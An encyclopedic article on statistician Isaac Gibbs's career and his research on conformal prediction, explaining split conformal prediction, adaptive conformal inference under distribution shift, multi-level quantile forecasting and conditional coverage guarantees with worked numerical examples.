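# Isaac Gibbs: career and work on conformal prediction

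## Career from McGill to Berkeley, and what conformal prediction guarantees

Isaac Gibbs is a statistician who works on conformal prediction, a family of methods that put error guarantees on the predictions of statistical and machine-learning models. A model often returns a single best guess, with no reliable indication of how far off it may be. Conformal prediction turns that guess into a prediction set, a range or list of values meant to contain the true outcome with a probability fixed in advance, such as 90%. It does not require knowing how the model works, so the same method can be used with a neural network or a straight-line fit.

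In most of his papers, Gibbs tries to overcome the limits of the standard method. In 2021 he and Emmanuel Candès, his doctoral adviser, published a method for data whose behaviour changes over time. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025), which Gibbs wrote with Ding and Tibshirani, treats that 2021 paper as the beginning of online conformal prediction, the branch of the field in which outcomes arrive one after another. His later work concerns coverage for particular groups of cases and the reliability of text written by language models.

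### Education and posts

Gibbs earned a BSc in mathematics and computer science at McGill University in Montreal. His first two papers have little to do with prediction. The first, published with five co-authors in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* in 2019, compared placentas by gene activity and tissue structure. It found that placentas from pregnancies with poor fetal growth but normal blood pressure fall into subtypes much like those of preeclampsia, a disorder that raises the mother's blood pressure. The second, published with L. Chen in *Advances in Applied Probability* in 2020, is pure probability theory. Gibbs and Chen studied the Voronoi cells of randomly scattered points, where each point's cell is the region closer to it than to any other point. They examined how these cells behave in the limit, without assuming that the points are spread evenly.

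He then went to Stanford for a PhD in statistics under Candès, which he finished in 2024. Wayne State University's notice for an October 2023 talk, *Conformal Inference with Conditional Guarantees*, lists him as a fourth-year student, so he started in about 2020. His thesis is very probably *Expanded Coverage Guarantees for Conformal Inference*. The Stanford Department of Statistics' *Alumni* page lists that title under Candès's supervision, two entries away from a thesis that the department dates to 2024, and the title describes Gibbs's doctoral papers well.

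Gibbs moved from Stanford to the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2026, his homepage listed him as a postdoctoral researcher in the Department of Statistics, advised by Ryan Tibshirani. McGill University's announcement of his 3 December 2025 talk, *Uncertainty quantification for black-box models with conditional guarantees*, also lists him at Berkeley. An undated Georgia Tech notice for a talk of the same name lists his interests as predictive inference, distribution-free uncertainty quantification, online learning and high-dimensional statistics.

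### Collaborators and main papers

Candès holds a chair in mathematics and statistics at Stanford, and his interests range from signal processing to optimisation. He received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2017, according to Stanford University's *Emmanuel Candes* profile, and won the 2026 Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences. He co-authored every conformal prediction paper on Gibbs's homepage.

John Cherian, a fellow student, completed his PhD under Candès in 2025. The Stanford Department of Statistics gave him the theory prize in its *2025 Department Dissertation Awards* (2025), citing his results on conformal inference with conditional guarantees among other work. He worked with Gibbs and Candès on coverage for groups of cases and on language models. He has also worked on election forecasting as a consultant to *The Washington Post*.

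Tibshirani earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2011 and taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2022, according to the IMS New Researchers Conference's *Ryan Tibshirani* (2025). In 2023 he received the COPSS Presidents' Award, a leading prize for younger statisticians. With Gibbs and Tiffany Ding, also at Berkeley, he wrote the 2025 paper on forecasting at several probability levels.

A second paper from Berkeley, *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025), turns from prediction sets to building a single predictor for people with different needs. Suppose a weather service publishes one probability of rain, and thousands of people who differ in how much they mind a false alarm or a soaking act on it. The predictor should serve each of them nearly as well as the best predictor for that person from some fixed class. One established approach requires forecasts that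 match observed frequencies and are also unbiased however one reweights the cases by their features. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that this requirement is stricter than necessary. With n training cases, the error in meeting it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/5), whereas methods that target the decisions directly reach n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors and for a class of fixed complexity. At 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.025 and 0.01. Earlier methods with the faster rate produced a complicated, randomized predictor, and the paper provides one without randomness.

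The main papers are listed below. NeurIPS is a large annual machine-learning conference. The preprint years 2022 and 2023 come from *Publications and Preprints*, an older version of Gibbs's list.

- *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift*, with Candès (NeurIPS 2021, oral presentation), adjusts prediction sets as the data change.
- *Conformal inference for online prediction with arbitrary distribution shifts*, with Candès (preprint 2022, *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 2024), sets the speed of that adjustment automatically.
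- *Conformal prediction with conditional guarantees*, with Cherian and Candès (preprint 2023, *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society: Series B* 2025), provides coverage for chosen groups.
- Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (NeurIPS), filter doubtful claims out of a language model's answers.
- *Characterizing the training-conditional coverage of full conformal inference in high dimensions*, with Candès (preprint 2025), studies coverage when a model has very many features.
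- *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, with Tibshirani (preprint, October 2025), serves many decision makers with one predictor.
- *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, with Ding and Tibshirani (preprint, December 2025), introduces MultiQT, which corrects forecasts at several probability levels at once.

### How split conformal prediction works

Most of these papers build on or depart from a procedure called split conformal prediction. One example of its use starts with a model that predicts a house's sale price from its size, age and location, and a set of past sales with known prices.

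1. **Fit a model.** Divide the past sales at random into two parts and fit the model on the first part only.
2. **Score the calibration set.** The second part is the calibration set. For each sale in it, compute a conformity score, a number saying how far the outcome lies from what the model predicts. The simplest choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the predicted price of a house with features x and y is the price it fetched.
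3. **Take a threshold.** Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. For a target error rate α, pick the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration scores and a 10% error target the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. **Form the prediction set.** For a new house, include every price whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the 90th smallest error was $40,000 and the model predicts $300,000, the set runs from $260,000 to $340,000.

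The guarantee rests on one assumption, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable: their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this. Now imagine that the new house has already sold, and put its score in with the 99 others. There are 100 scores, and if order carries no information then the new one is as likely to be the smallest as the largest, or to hold any rank in between. The prediction set contains the true price exactly when the new score ranks 90th or lower. Ignoring ties, that happens with probability 90/100. (Ties can only raise the figure.)

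This also explains the n + 1 in step 3. With 100 calibration scores, the new case makes 101, and the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. That is below the 90% target, so the rule uses the 91st. With only eight calibration scores, the rule would need the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the prediction set must include every possible price to guarantee 90% coverage.

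The argument works for a model of any quality. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, so the threshold is large and the intervals are wide, but they still contain the true value 90% of the time. The argument also doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. Sesia and Favaro (2026), in *Elements of Conformal Prediction for Statisticians*, attribute the method's appeal to these two features. The argument does require that the model was not trained on the calibration cases. A model usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so thresholds based on its training errors would be too small.

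Setting data aside leaves the model fewer cases to learn from. An older variant, full conformal prediction, avoids this by adding the new case to the training data with a trial outcome, refitting the model, and checking whether the trial outcome's score stands out. In its plain form, it repeats these steps for every candidate outcome, which takes far more computing.

The user is free to choose the score, and that choice determines what the set covers. In *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction...*, Archambault (2026) put intervals around a neural network's prediction of the radiation dose in each voxel, or small cube, of a patient's body. Scoring each patient by the worst voxel gives intervals that hold in all voxels of a future patient at once, with the chosen probability. Scoring by a quantile of the voxel errors guarantees only that a prescribed share of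 the voxels is covered. On head-and-neck cases, both versions reached coverage consistent with their targets, but the worst-voxel intervals were conservative and the quantile intervals were narrower. The quantile intervals are therefore more useful to a clinician who can tolerate errors in a few voxels.

### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over two things. The first is the random draw of the calibration sample. Someone who uses the method usually has one calibration set, and its threshold may be a little too low or too high. Training-conditional coverage is the coverage on new cases when the fitting and calibration data are held fixed. For 99 scores drawn independently from a continuous distribution, it varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a particular user's coverage might well be 87% without the user knowing it. With 9,999 scores,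 the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 points.

The second kind of averaging is over new cases, and more calibration data do not remove it. Statisticians call coverage averaged in this way marginal coverage. Suppose four fifths of house sales are ordinary suburban homes, whose prices the model predicts well, and one fifth are odd rural properties. The single threshold of $40,000 might cover 95% of the suburban sales and 70% of the rural ones. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds. But the intervals miss 30% of rural sale prices, three times the advertised rate, and are wider than necessary for suburban homes.

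Each buyer would like conditional coverage, meaning coverage for cases with given features. The marginal guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9, where C(X) is the prediction set for a case with features X and Y is its outcome. The conditional version is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, argued that the marginal guarantee is not enough for many practical applications. Tibshirani was also one of the four authors, so both of Gibbs's later advisers had worked on this problem before he did.

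According to the abstract of Gibbs's talk at McGill University, no method can achieve the full conditional guarantee from a finite sample without modelling assumptions. The exception is a method whose prediction sets are too wide to be useful. When features vary continuously, no past sale matches the new house in every respect, so the data alone cannot show how much prices vary for houses exactly like it. One has to assume that prices vary in similar ways for similar houses, which is the sort of assumption conformal prediction was designed to avoid. The 2023 method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès provides guarantees that fall between an average over everyone and a promise to each individual.

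Coverage can be uneven even when the data are exchangeable, and the guarantee no longer applies when they are not. House prices, epidemics and electricity demand drift, and after a distribution shift, a change in the process that generates the data, old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. The new score is then not equally likely to hold each rank, so the counting argument no longer works. For example, if pricing errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and their spread doubles after a market shock, an interval calibrated to cover 90% of sales covers about 59%. Adding more sales from before the shock would only make the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise. Adaptive conformal inference, its successor and MultiQT drop the assumption of exchangeability and aim instead for the right coverage over a long run of predictions.

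## Coverage over time when the data change

In the earlier example, a market shock doubles the spread of a house-price model's errors, so the old threshold becomes too small. The old scores are still useful, because the threshold that would have given 99.9% coverage before the shock gives 90% after it. Gibbs and Candès (2021) used this observation in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* to develop adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which finds the replacement threshold by trial and error. ACI keeps the target error rate fixed, say at 0.1, and adjusts the level, which is the error rate used to read the threshold off past scores. Here the right level falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

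### An error rate adjusted after every outcome

At each step the forecaster forms a prediction set, observes the outcome and updates the level:

next level = current level + step size × (target error − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set did not contain the outcome and 0 if it did. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With a target of 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which raises the threshold and widens the next set. A hit raises the level by 0.0005 and narrows the next set slightly. Nine hits offset one miss, so the level stops drifting only when about one outcome in ten is a miss.

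The long-run guarantee holds because the level cannot wander far. Below 0, the rule puts every possible outcome in the set, so the next outcome must be a hit and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and the level falls. One update moves the level by less than the step size, which confines it to the range from −0.005 to 1.005. Adding up T updates gives

last level − first level = step size × (T × target error − number of misses)

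After dividing both sides by T × step size, the right side is the target minus the average error, and the left side is a bounded number divided by one that grows with T. The left side therefore approaches zero and the average error approaches the target, no matter how the data are generated or how poor the model is.

For a first level of 0.1, the bound on the gap between average error and target is (0.9 + 0.005)/(0.005 × T), or 181/T. That is 0.181 after 1,000 steps and 0.0181 after 10,000, or about four and forty years of daily stock prices. A gap of 0.181 is a weak guarantee for a target of 0.1, but most of it allows for error below the target, when the sets are wider than necessary. By the same calculation, the average error can exceed the target by at most 21/T, so after 1,000 steps it is no higher than 12.1%. Sets that are much too wide can persist for longer, since an unbroken run of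 hits takes 1,800 steps to raise the level from 0.1 to 1. Over a month of trading the guarantee is almost useless, because it allows 23 misses in a row, the number needed to bring the level below 0.

### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès first tried ACI on stock volatility, measured as the square of the daily return. They predicted each day's volatility from the previous day's using GARCH(1,1), a standard financial model, which they refitted daily on the last 1,250 trading days. The conformity score was the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility. The comparison method used the same model and the same recent scores but kept the level at 0.1, so any difference came only from ACI's changing level.

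Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over a moving window of 500 days. Even a perfect method's coverage would vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so for comparison they also plotted independent random misses at a 10% rate. ACI's coverage stayed within that natural variation. The fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90%, and the method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The main results show four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so these results exaggerate how often a fixed level goes wrong. ACI performed well on all twelve.

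ACI is also sensitive to the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès left out the division by predicted volatility, local coverage swung much more widely around 90%. Without the division, the error grows and shrinks with the market's volatility, so the right level keeps changing and ACI has to keep adjusting. A larger step size helped only partly.

The second experiment used the 2020 US presidential election. *The Washington Post* had predicted county vote totals on election night with conformalized quantile regression, which fits a lower and an upper limit for the outcome and then shifts both by a conformal threshold. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of that method for Joe Biden's votes in 3,111 counties, using demographic features and the Democratic vote in 2016. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone. With a fixed level, coverage dropped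 sharply at the changes of time zone, while ACI held it near 90% throughout. The test was easier than the real task because the random order within zones left out the late reporting of large urban counties on a real election night.

### The objection to time-averaged coverage

A forecaster can meet the long-run guarantee with sets that carry no information. For 90% coverage, it can issue nine sets that contain every possible value, then one empty set, and repeat. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give a random version in which each set is empty with probability 10% and otherwise contains every possible value. Its coverage is exactly 90% at every step, averaged over the random choice.

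ACI itself degenerates in this way when the step size is very large. With a step size of 10, a hit raises the level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, nine of every ten sets are then empty or all-inclusive. Yet the bound on the average error after 1,000 steps improves from 0.181 to about 0.001. The long-run guarantee is therefore a poor reason to trust ACI at any step size. The test over 500-day windows doesn't show that ACI is trustworthy either, because the alternating scheme would pass it perfectly.

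The 2021 paper does have a result about single steps, which assumes that the environment moves at random among hidden states, each with its own distribution, and that the model and calibration scores stay fixed. Once the process has settled down, coverage at a typical step is close to the target if the right level changes slowly. The best step size is proportional to the square root of the average change in that level. The bound is loose. When the right level moves by an average of 0.0000125 per step, the best step size is 0.005, and even with ideal scores the bound allows a root-mean-square deviation from the target of about seven percentage points.

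### Choosing the step size automatically

In practice, the rate of change is unknown and may vary. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) therefore use past performance to choose the step size. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs eight copies of ACI side by side, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, it finds the highest level whose set would still have contained that outcome. It then assigns each copy a pinball loss based on the distance between the copy's level and that one. With a 10% target, the loss for a level that was too high, and so produced a miss, is nine times the loss for a level that was too low by the same amount.

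Each copy's weight shrinks exponentially with its loss, and the method issues the weighted average of the eight copies' levels. At each step it also redistributes a small share of the total weight (0.1% in the experiments) equally among the copies. Without this, a copy with a large step size could lose nearly all its weight in a calm period and take too long to regain it after a shock.

The theory no longer assumes, as the earlier local result did, that the forecaster knows the size of the shift, that the data come from a hidden Markov model (the random hidden states above), or that nobody refits the prediction model. Over any stretch of a chosen length, the issued levels stay close on average to the right ones if the right levels change slowly and the scores are spread smoothly enough. However, DtACI with constant tuning settings no longer guarantees exact long-run coverage, and Gibbs and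 Candès found a small bias in practice. Letting the settings shrink to zero restores the guarantee, but it also gives old data more weight and slows the response to new shifts. They preferred to accept the bias, which seems reasonable because the exact guarantee rules out so little.

On the stocks Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae, DtACI kept local coverage near 90% with both the divided and the undivided score, without retuning. The COVID-19 task was to predict each US county's average daily cases one week ahead, using recent cases and a Facebook survey asking whether people knew someone locally with the disease. Gibbs and Candès showed results for four large urban counties with complete data. DtACI corrected for successive waves in all four, whereas a fixed level gave large swings in some counties and a persistent bias in others. AgACI, another method for choosing ACI's step size,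 did about as well on these data. In simulations, it responded more slowly than DtACI when the size of the shifts changed abruptly, because it gives old and recent performance similar weight. When nothing changed, AgACI was slightly better than DtACI.

Osbert Bastani and colleagues argued in 2022 that ACI might get its coverage merely by reacting to past mistakes, with a level that swings from far too low to far too high. Gibbs and Candès tested for this more directly by grouping the trading days by the level in force. If DtACI were only swinging, coverage would exceed 90% on days with a low level and fall short on days with a high one. The alternating scheme, for example, would have 100% coverage at one level and none at the other. DtACI's coverage was almost exactly 90% in most groups, so it is clearly doing more than balancing its mistakes, although coverage could still be uneven among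 days with the same level.

### Measuring the error at every step

Liang and colleagues propose replacing time-averaged coverage with a stricter measure. At each step, they take the probability that the set will contain the outcome, given all past data, and record its absolute distance from the target. They call the expected sum of these distances training-conditional cumulative regret. With a 90% target, a method that alternates daily between 80% and 100% coverage has no error on average, but it adds 0.1 to the regret every day. The scheme of nine all-inclusive sets and one empty set adds an average of 0.18 per step.

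They also designed DriftOCP, a method for this measure. It holds the threshold fixed until the miss rate over some recent stretch differs from the target by more than chance would explain, then starts calibrating afresh. With N abrupt changes over T steps, its regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. No method that sets its thresholds from past scores can improve on that rate in the worst case.

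In simulations of 10,000 steps, ACI with a large step size reacted quickly to changes but was erratic when the data were stable. With a small step size, it was steadier but slower to react. The best step size differed from one setting to another, which confirms the problem that led Gibbs and Candès to DtACI. DriftOCP did about as well as ACI with the best step size chosen in hindsight, but the comparison did not include DtACI. The theory assumes that successive outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for stock volatility or epidemics, where one day's value is a good predictor of the next. Regret is also hard to measure outside a simulation, because real data include only one outcome per step and not the underlying probability.

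Liang and colleagues point out that the new measure also has a loophole. A method that divides the range of possible outcomes into many thin slices and keeps the first 90% of each will cover about 90% of any sufficiently smooth distribution without using the data. Even accurate coverage at every step is therefore not enough without some restriction on the shape or size of the sets, so for part of their theory they consider only sets made up of a limited number of intervals.

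### Correcting forecasts at several levels

Many forecasters publish several quantile forecasts instead of one interval. A 90% quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should be at or below 90% of the time. For example, a retailer who stocks up to a 95% forecast of weekly demand should run out in at most 5% of weeks. Ding and colleagues' method, MultiQT, corrects all these forecasts at once and keeps them in order, so that the 50% forecast never exceeds the 60% one.

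It builds on the quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani published in 2023. The tracker adds a correction to an existing forecast and adjusts the correction directly, in the units of the outcome. With a step size of 10 deaths, an outcome above the 90% forecast raises the correction by 9, and any other outcome lowers it by 1. As with ACI, the long-run frequency matches the target, provided that the original forecast's errors are bounded.

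Running a separate tracker at each quantile level can put the forecasts out of order. On weekly COVID-19 death forecasts, Ding and colleagues found that separate correction made at least two quantiles cross at 87% of time steps on average. Sorting the forecasts afterwards restores the order but can destroy the calibration. They constructed a repeating cycle of eight outcomes in which separate trackers for the 50% and 75% levels cover four and six outcomes, as they should. At the third step, the 50% forecast is above the 75% forecast and the outcome lies between them. Sorting swaps the two forecasts, so the 50% level now misses the outcome and the 75% level covers it. The published forecasts therefore cover three and seven outcomes in every cycle. The trackers never correct this error because they update using the unsorted forecasts.

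MultiQT keeps two sets of corrections, one hidden and one issued. Suppose the hidden corrections give a 50% forecast of 112 deaths and a 60% forecast of 108. The ordering step, called isotonic regression, replaces neighbouring forecasts that are out of order with their average, so the method issues 110 for both. It then updates the hidden corrections according to whether the *issued* forecasts covered the outcome. If 115 people die, both forecasts were too low, and with a step size of 10 the hidden values rise by 5 and 6, to 117 and 114. If 105 die, they fall by 5 and 4, to 107 and 104. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from four deaths to three. Starting each update from the issued corrections instead would discard what the hidden ones had accumulated, and Ding and colleagues prove that this version can fail too.

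Their guarantee again concerns average coverage over time, but now holds at every level simultaneously. The coverage error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, compared with 1/T for a single tracker. A second result limits how much the corrections can worsen the pinball loss, which penalises forecasts for being far from the outcome and so discourages uselessly wide ranges. Increasing the step size improves the bound on coverage but worsens the bound on loss.

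Ding and colleagues tested MultiQT on 15 teams' forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states, made one to four weeks ahead at 23 quantile levels. For the longer horizons, they used a version that waits for the delayed outcomes. Averaged over states, calibration improved for every team at every horizon, and for most teams the remaining error was close to zero. The pinball loss changed little and often fell slightly.

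The energy data consisted of day-ahead forecasts for 264 wind sites and 226 proposed solar sites in Texas during 2018, at 99 quantile levels. At 10 a.m., one of six hours tested, the original wind forecasts were generally too high and the solar forecasts too narrow. MultiQT brought both close to perfect calibration. It never raised the average pinball loss substantially, and it generally reduced the loss greatly for the solar forecasts, which had been very poorly calibrated.

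## Coverage for particular groups and in high dimensions

Coverage that is right on average over time can still be too low for rural houses. The buyer of a rural house wants conditional coverage, which holds for houses like that one. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and later Barber and colleagues, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every case without assumptions about the data.

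To see why, we can compare our world with a second one, identical except that houses almost exactly like one particular house always sell for $5 million. If "almost exactly" is narrow enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain no such house in either world, so the method must treat the house the same way in both. It has to include $5 million with probability 90% in the second world, and therefore in ours too. The same argument works for any other price, so the prediction set must contain each conceivable price with probability 90%. The argument fails only when identical cases recur. For example, if there are three types of house and plenty of sales of each, calibrating each type separately gives every buyer 90% coverage.

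### From one average to many

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, started from the fact that exact conditional coverage at 90% is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (hit − 0.9)] = 0 for every function f of the features,

where hit is 1 if the prediction set contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. The function f acts as a weight on cases. If f equals 1 everywhere, the equation states marginal coverage. If f is 1 for rural houses and 0 for all others, it states 90% coverage for rural houses. If f is the age of the house, it states 90% coverage in a market that has shifted towards older houses, with each house's chance of coming up for sale multiplied by its age. This is a covariate shift: the mix of houses changes, but the way prices depend on features does not.

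No useful method can satisfy the equation for all functions, so Gibbs and his co-authors let the user choose a smaller class. Coverage then holds under every shift in that class at once. Earlier methods, including one published by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, handled a single covariate shift that the user had to know or estimate.

### A trial score in the regression

Split conformal prediction is the simplest case of their method. Its threshold is the constant that minimises the pinball loss over the calibration scores and a trial value for the new case's unknown score. At a 90% target, this loss penalises a score above the threshold nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about nine tenths of the scores fall below the best constant. Gibbs and colleagues replace the constant with a function from the chosen class. For overlapping groups, the threshold might be $35,000,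 plus $30,000 for a rural house, plus $10,000 for one built before 1900.

1. Compute the conformity scores of the calibration set as usual.
2. Pick a trial value for the new house's score.
3. Fit the threshold function by quantile regression to the calibration scores and the trial score together.
4. Accept the trial value if it does not exceed the fitted threshold for the new house.
5. Find the largest acceptable value, and include every price whose score is no larger.

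Once one trial value fails, all larger ones fail too, so a search by repeated halving finds the cut-off without trying every value.

The guarantee holds because the threshold minimizes the pinball loss. Raising the threshold slightly for rural houses increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for each rural score below it and decreases the loss by 0.9 per unit for each one above it. These effects cancel at the minimum, so nine tenths of the rural scores must lie below the threshold. When the trial value equals the new house's true score, these scores include the new house's, and the new house is exchangeable with the other rural houses. Its score therefore has a 90% chance of falling below the threshold. The same reasoning applies to every group in the class, whether or not the groups overlap.

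The balance is slightly off because a quantile regression passes exactly through some of the scores, and the method counts those as covered. Coverage in each group is therefore at least 90% and, if the scores have a continuous distribution, at most

90% + number of groups / ((n + 1) × probability of the group).

If there are 20 groups and one of them makes up 10% of cases, then with 9,999 calibration cases, coverage in that group is guaranteed to be between 90% and 92%. With 999 calibration cases, the upper limit rises to 110%, so only the lower limit of 90% is informative. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group.

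Earlier methods also addressed coverage for groups. Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, calibrates each group separately and cannot handle overlapping groups. Barber and colleagues allowed overlaps, but their prediction sets can be far too wide. In 2023, Jung and colleagues ran an ordinary quantile regression on group membership without a trial score. Their guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, so in that respect it is stronger than the guarantee of Gibbs and his co-authors, which averages over calibration sets. But in simulations, the ordinary regression's coverage fell visibly short of the 90% target when it had one parameter for every 10 or 20 calibration cases, while the version with the trial score stayed close to the target.

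*Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the ordinary regression's group guarantees for a given calibration set are minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate. The trial score therefore probably adds little when there are few groups and plenty of data, but it matters when there are many groups relative to the amount of data.

### Shifts that nobody has listed

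A user who cannot list the relevant groups may want protection against any smooth shift, such as a shift towards houses that resemble a given house. The class of functions then has infinitely many dimensions. A regression this flexible passes through every score, including the trial score, so the prediction set contains every trial value.

Gibbs and his co-authors prevent this by penalising irregular threshold functions. The penalty flattens the threshold where it ought to rise, so coverage falls short of 90% among difficult cases. They can estimate the shortfall from the fitted function, however. For functions built from bell-shaped bumps, coverage under a weight f is approximately

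0.9 − 2 × penalty strength × ⟨g, f⟩ / average of f,

where g is the penalised part of the fitted threshold function and ⟨g, f⟩ is an inner product measuring how closely f lines up with it. The user no longer gets a promise of 90% under each shift, but does get an estimate of what coverage to expect. Any groups or features left out of the penalty keep nearly exact coverage. For the wider class of all functions with limited slope, the theory is much weaker, and the sets may be very conservative when there are more than a few features.

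### Crime rates and cell images

In the first experiment, Gibbs and his co-authors predicted violent crime per head in 1,994 US communities from nine features, including income, unemployment, age and racial make-up. They fitted a linear regression on 650 communities, calibrated on another 650 and tested on the remaining 694, repeating this over 200 random splits. They required exact coverage when weighting communities by their share of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and used a penalised function for the other features.

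The new method's miscoverage matched the 10% target overall and under all four weightings, while split conformal prediction's matched it only overall. The new method also improved coverage in communities in the top half, top 30% and top 10% for each racial group's share, although none of these categories was in the chosen class. The local coverage estimates showed too little coverage in communities with older populations and too much in those with high median incomes. For two communities checked more closely, the estimates agreed well with the coverage observed on the test data. The neighbourhoods used in this check were broad, each equivalent to a sample of about 275 of the 694 test communities, so it provides little evidence about narrower ones.

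Localized conformal prediction, Guan's 2022 method that gives more weight to calibration cases near the new one, produced similar deviations from 90% coverage in the same two neighbourhoods. Its theory guarantees exact local coverage only as the sample size approaches infinity, and provides no estimate of the deviation for finite samples.

The second experiment used microscope images to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. The images came from 51 laboratory experiments on four types of cell, and small differences in laboratory conditions made the images from some experiments harder to classify. A neural network was trained on 37 of the experiments. Gibbs and his co-authors used part of the data from the other 14 to train a second model to estimate the probability that an image came from each experiment, and used these probabilities as the features for the threshold.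 Coverage was then close to 90% for every experiment and cell type, whereas it varied widely under split conformal prediction. However, the calibration and test images came from the same 14 experiments, so the result does not show that coverage would hold in a new experiment.

### The price of the guarantee

The user has to choose the class, and a bad choice makes the results worse. When Gibbs and his co-authors added features unrelated to the outcome, the prediction sets grew and the worst deviation across features increased, although overall coverage did not deteriorate. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to form the groups by clustering similar inputs before calibration. On ten data sets, this reduced the average coverage gap between regions by 14.8% relative to split conformal prediction and increased set size by 3.0%. The gain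 is modest, and the algorithm's groups may not be the ones a regulator or patient cares about.

The sets can also be very large. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) compared several methods on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels and artificial corruptions such as fog. At the mildest level of corruption, the 2023 method of Gibbs and his co-authors covered the true label 88.9% of the time, but its sets contained 548.5 labels on average. Two versions of Correia and Louizos's method reached 92.7% and 94.8% coverage with averages of 17.8 and 29.4 labels. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, the 2023 method covered the true label 67.7% of the time, worse than the 79.6% obtained with no correction.

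The comparison put the 2023 method at a disadvantage. Correia and Louizos knew of no suitable class of shifts for these images, so they used the general version with bell-shaped bumps, and they calibrated on only 300 images. Their own method also had access to unlabelled images from the shifted distribution. The results suggest that the general version is a poor default for someone who has no idea which shifts to expect, but they are not evidence against the version for chosen groups.

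Another drawback is that the version with exact coverage draws a random number for each prediction, so two identical patients could receive quite different predictions. In a later simulation with 200 observations and 40 features, the average upper limit varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw, and the error rate ranged from about half the target to twice the target. Each new case also needs its own update of the regression, and the computing time for this grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of features.

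Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, avoid the repeated computation by fitting one regression for all new cases. Their method also allows groups that depend on the outcome, such as comments that really are toxic, whereas the 2023 method handles only groups defined by the features. For a given calibration set, the new method's error shrinks with the square root of the average number of calibration cases per group, which is the best possible rate. They also extended the trial-score approach to these groups. The error of that version, averaged over calibration sets, shrinks in proportion to the number of cases per group, but it again needs a regression for each new case.

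### Repairing ordinary quantile regression

In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) tried to keep the benefit of the trial score without the random draw. They address the bias caused by overfitting. In a simulation with 300 observations, this bias was visible with 15 or 30 features but not with one. With 90 features, a regression meant to miss 10% of new outcomes missed more than 20%, even though the true relationship was linear, as the model assumed. Such a regression passes exactly through about 91 of the 300 observations and counts them as covered. Many of them lie on the fitted function only because they influenced the fit, which a new observation does not.

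They proposed three corrections:

- *Level adjustment* asks the regression for a higher level than the user wants, such as 95% in order to get 90%. With more than about one feature for every ten observations, even a level near 100% was not enough in simulations, so the final version also includes a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero.
- *Additive adjustment* sets the intercept to a chosen constant and fits the other coefficients around it. This too failed with many features until they added a ridge penalty.
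- *Fixed dual thresholding* keeps the trial value of the 2023 method but replaces the random cut-off with a fixed one estimated from the training data. It still needs extra computation for every new case.

The level and additive adjustments need an estimate of coverage on new data for each candidate setting. Leave-one-out cross-validation provides this estimate by removing each observation in turn, refitting, and checking whether the new fit covers the removed observation. With 300 observations, this takes 300 regressions for every setting, but Gibbs and colleagues found a way to get the same estimate from a single regression.

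Solving a quantile regression also yields a number for each observation, called its dual variable, which measures how strongly the observation pulls the fitted function up or down. At the 90% level, this number is 0.9 for an observation above the function, −0.1 for one below it, and in between for one exactly on it. The leave-one-out fit, which omits the observation, would cover it if the number is negative and pass below it if the number is positive. The share of negative numbers is therefore the leave-one-out coverage.

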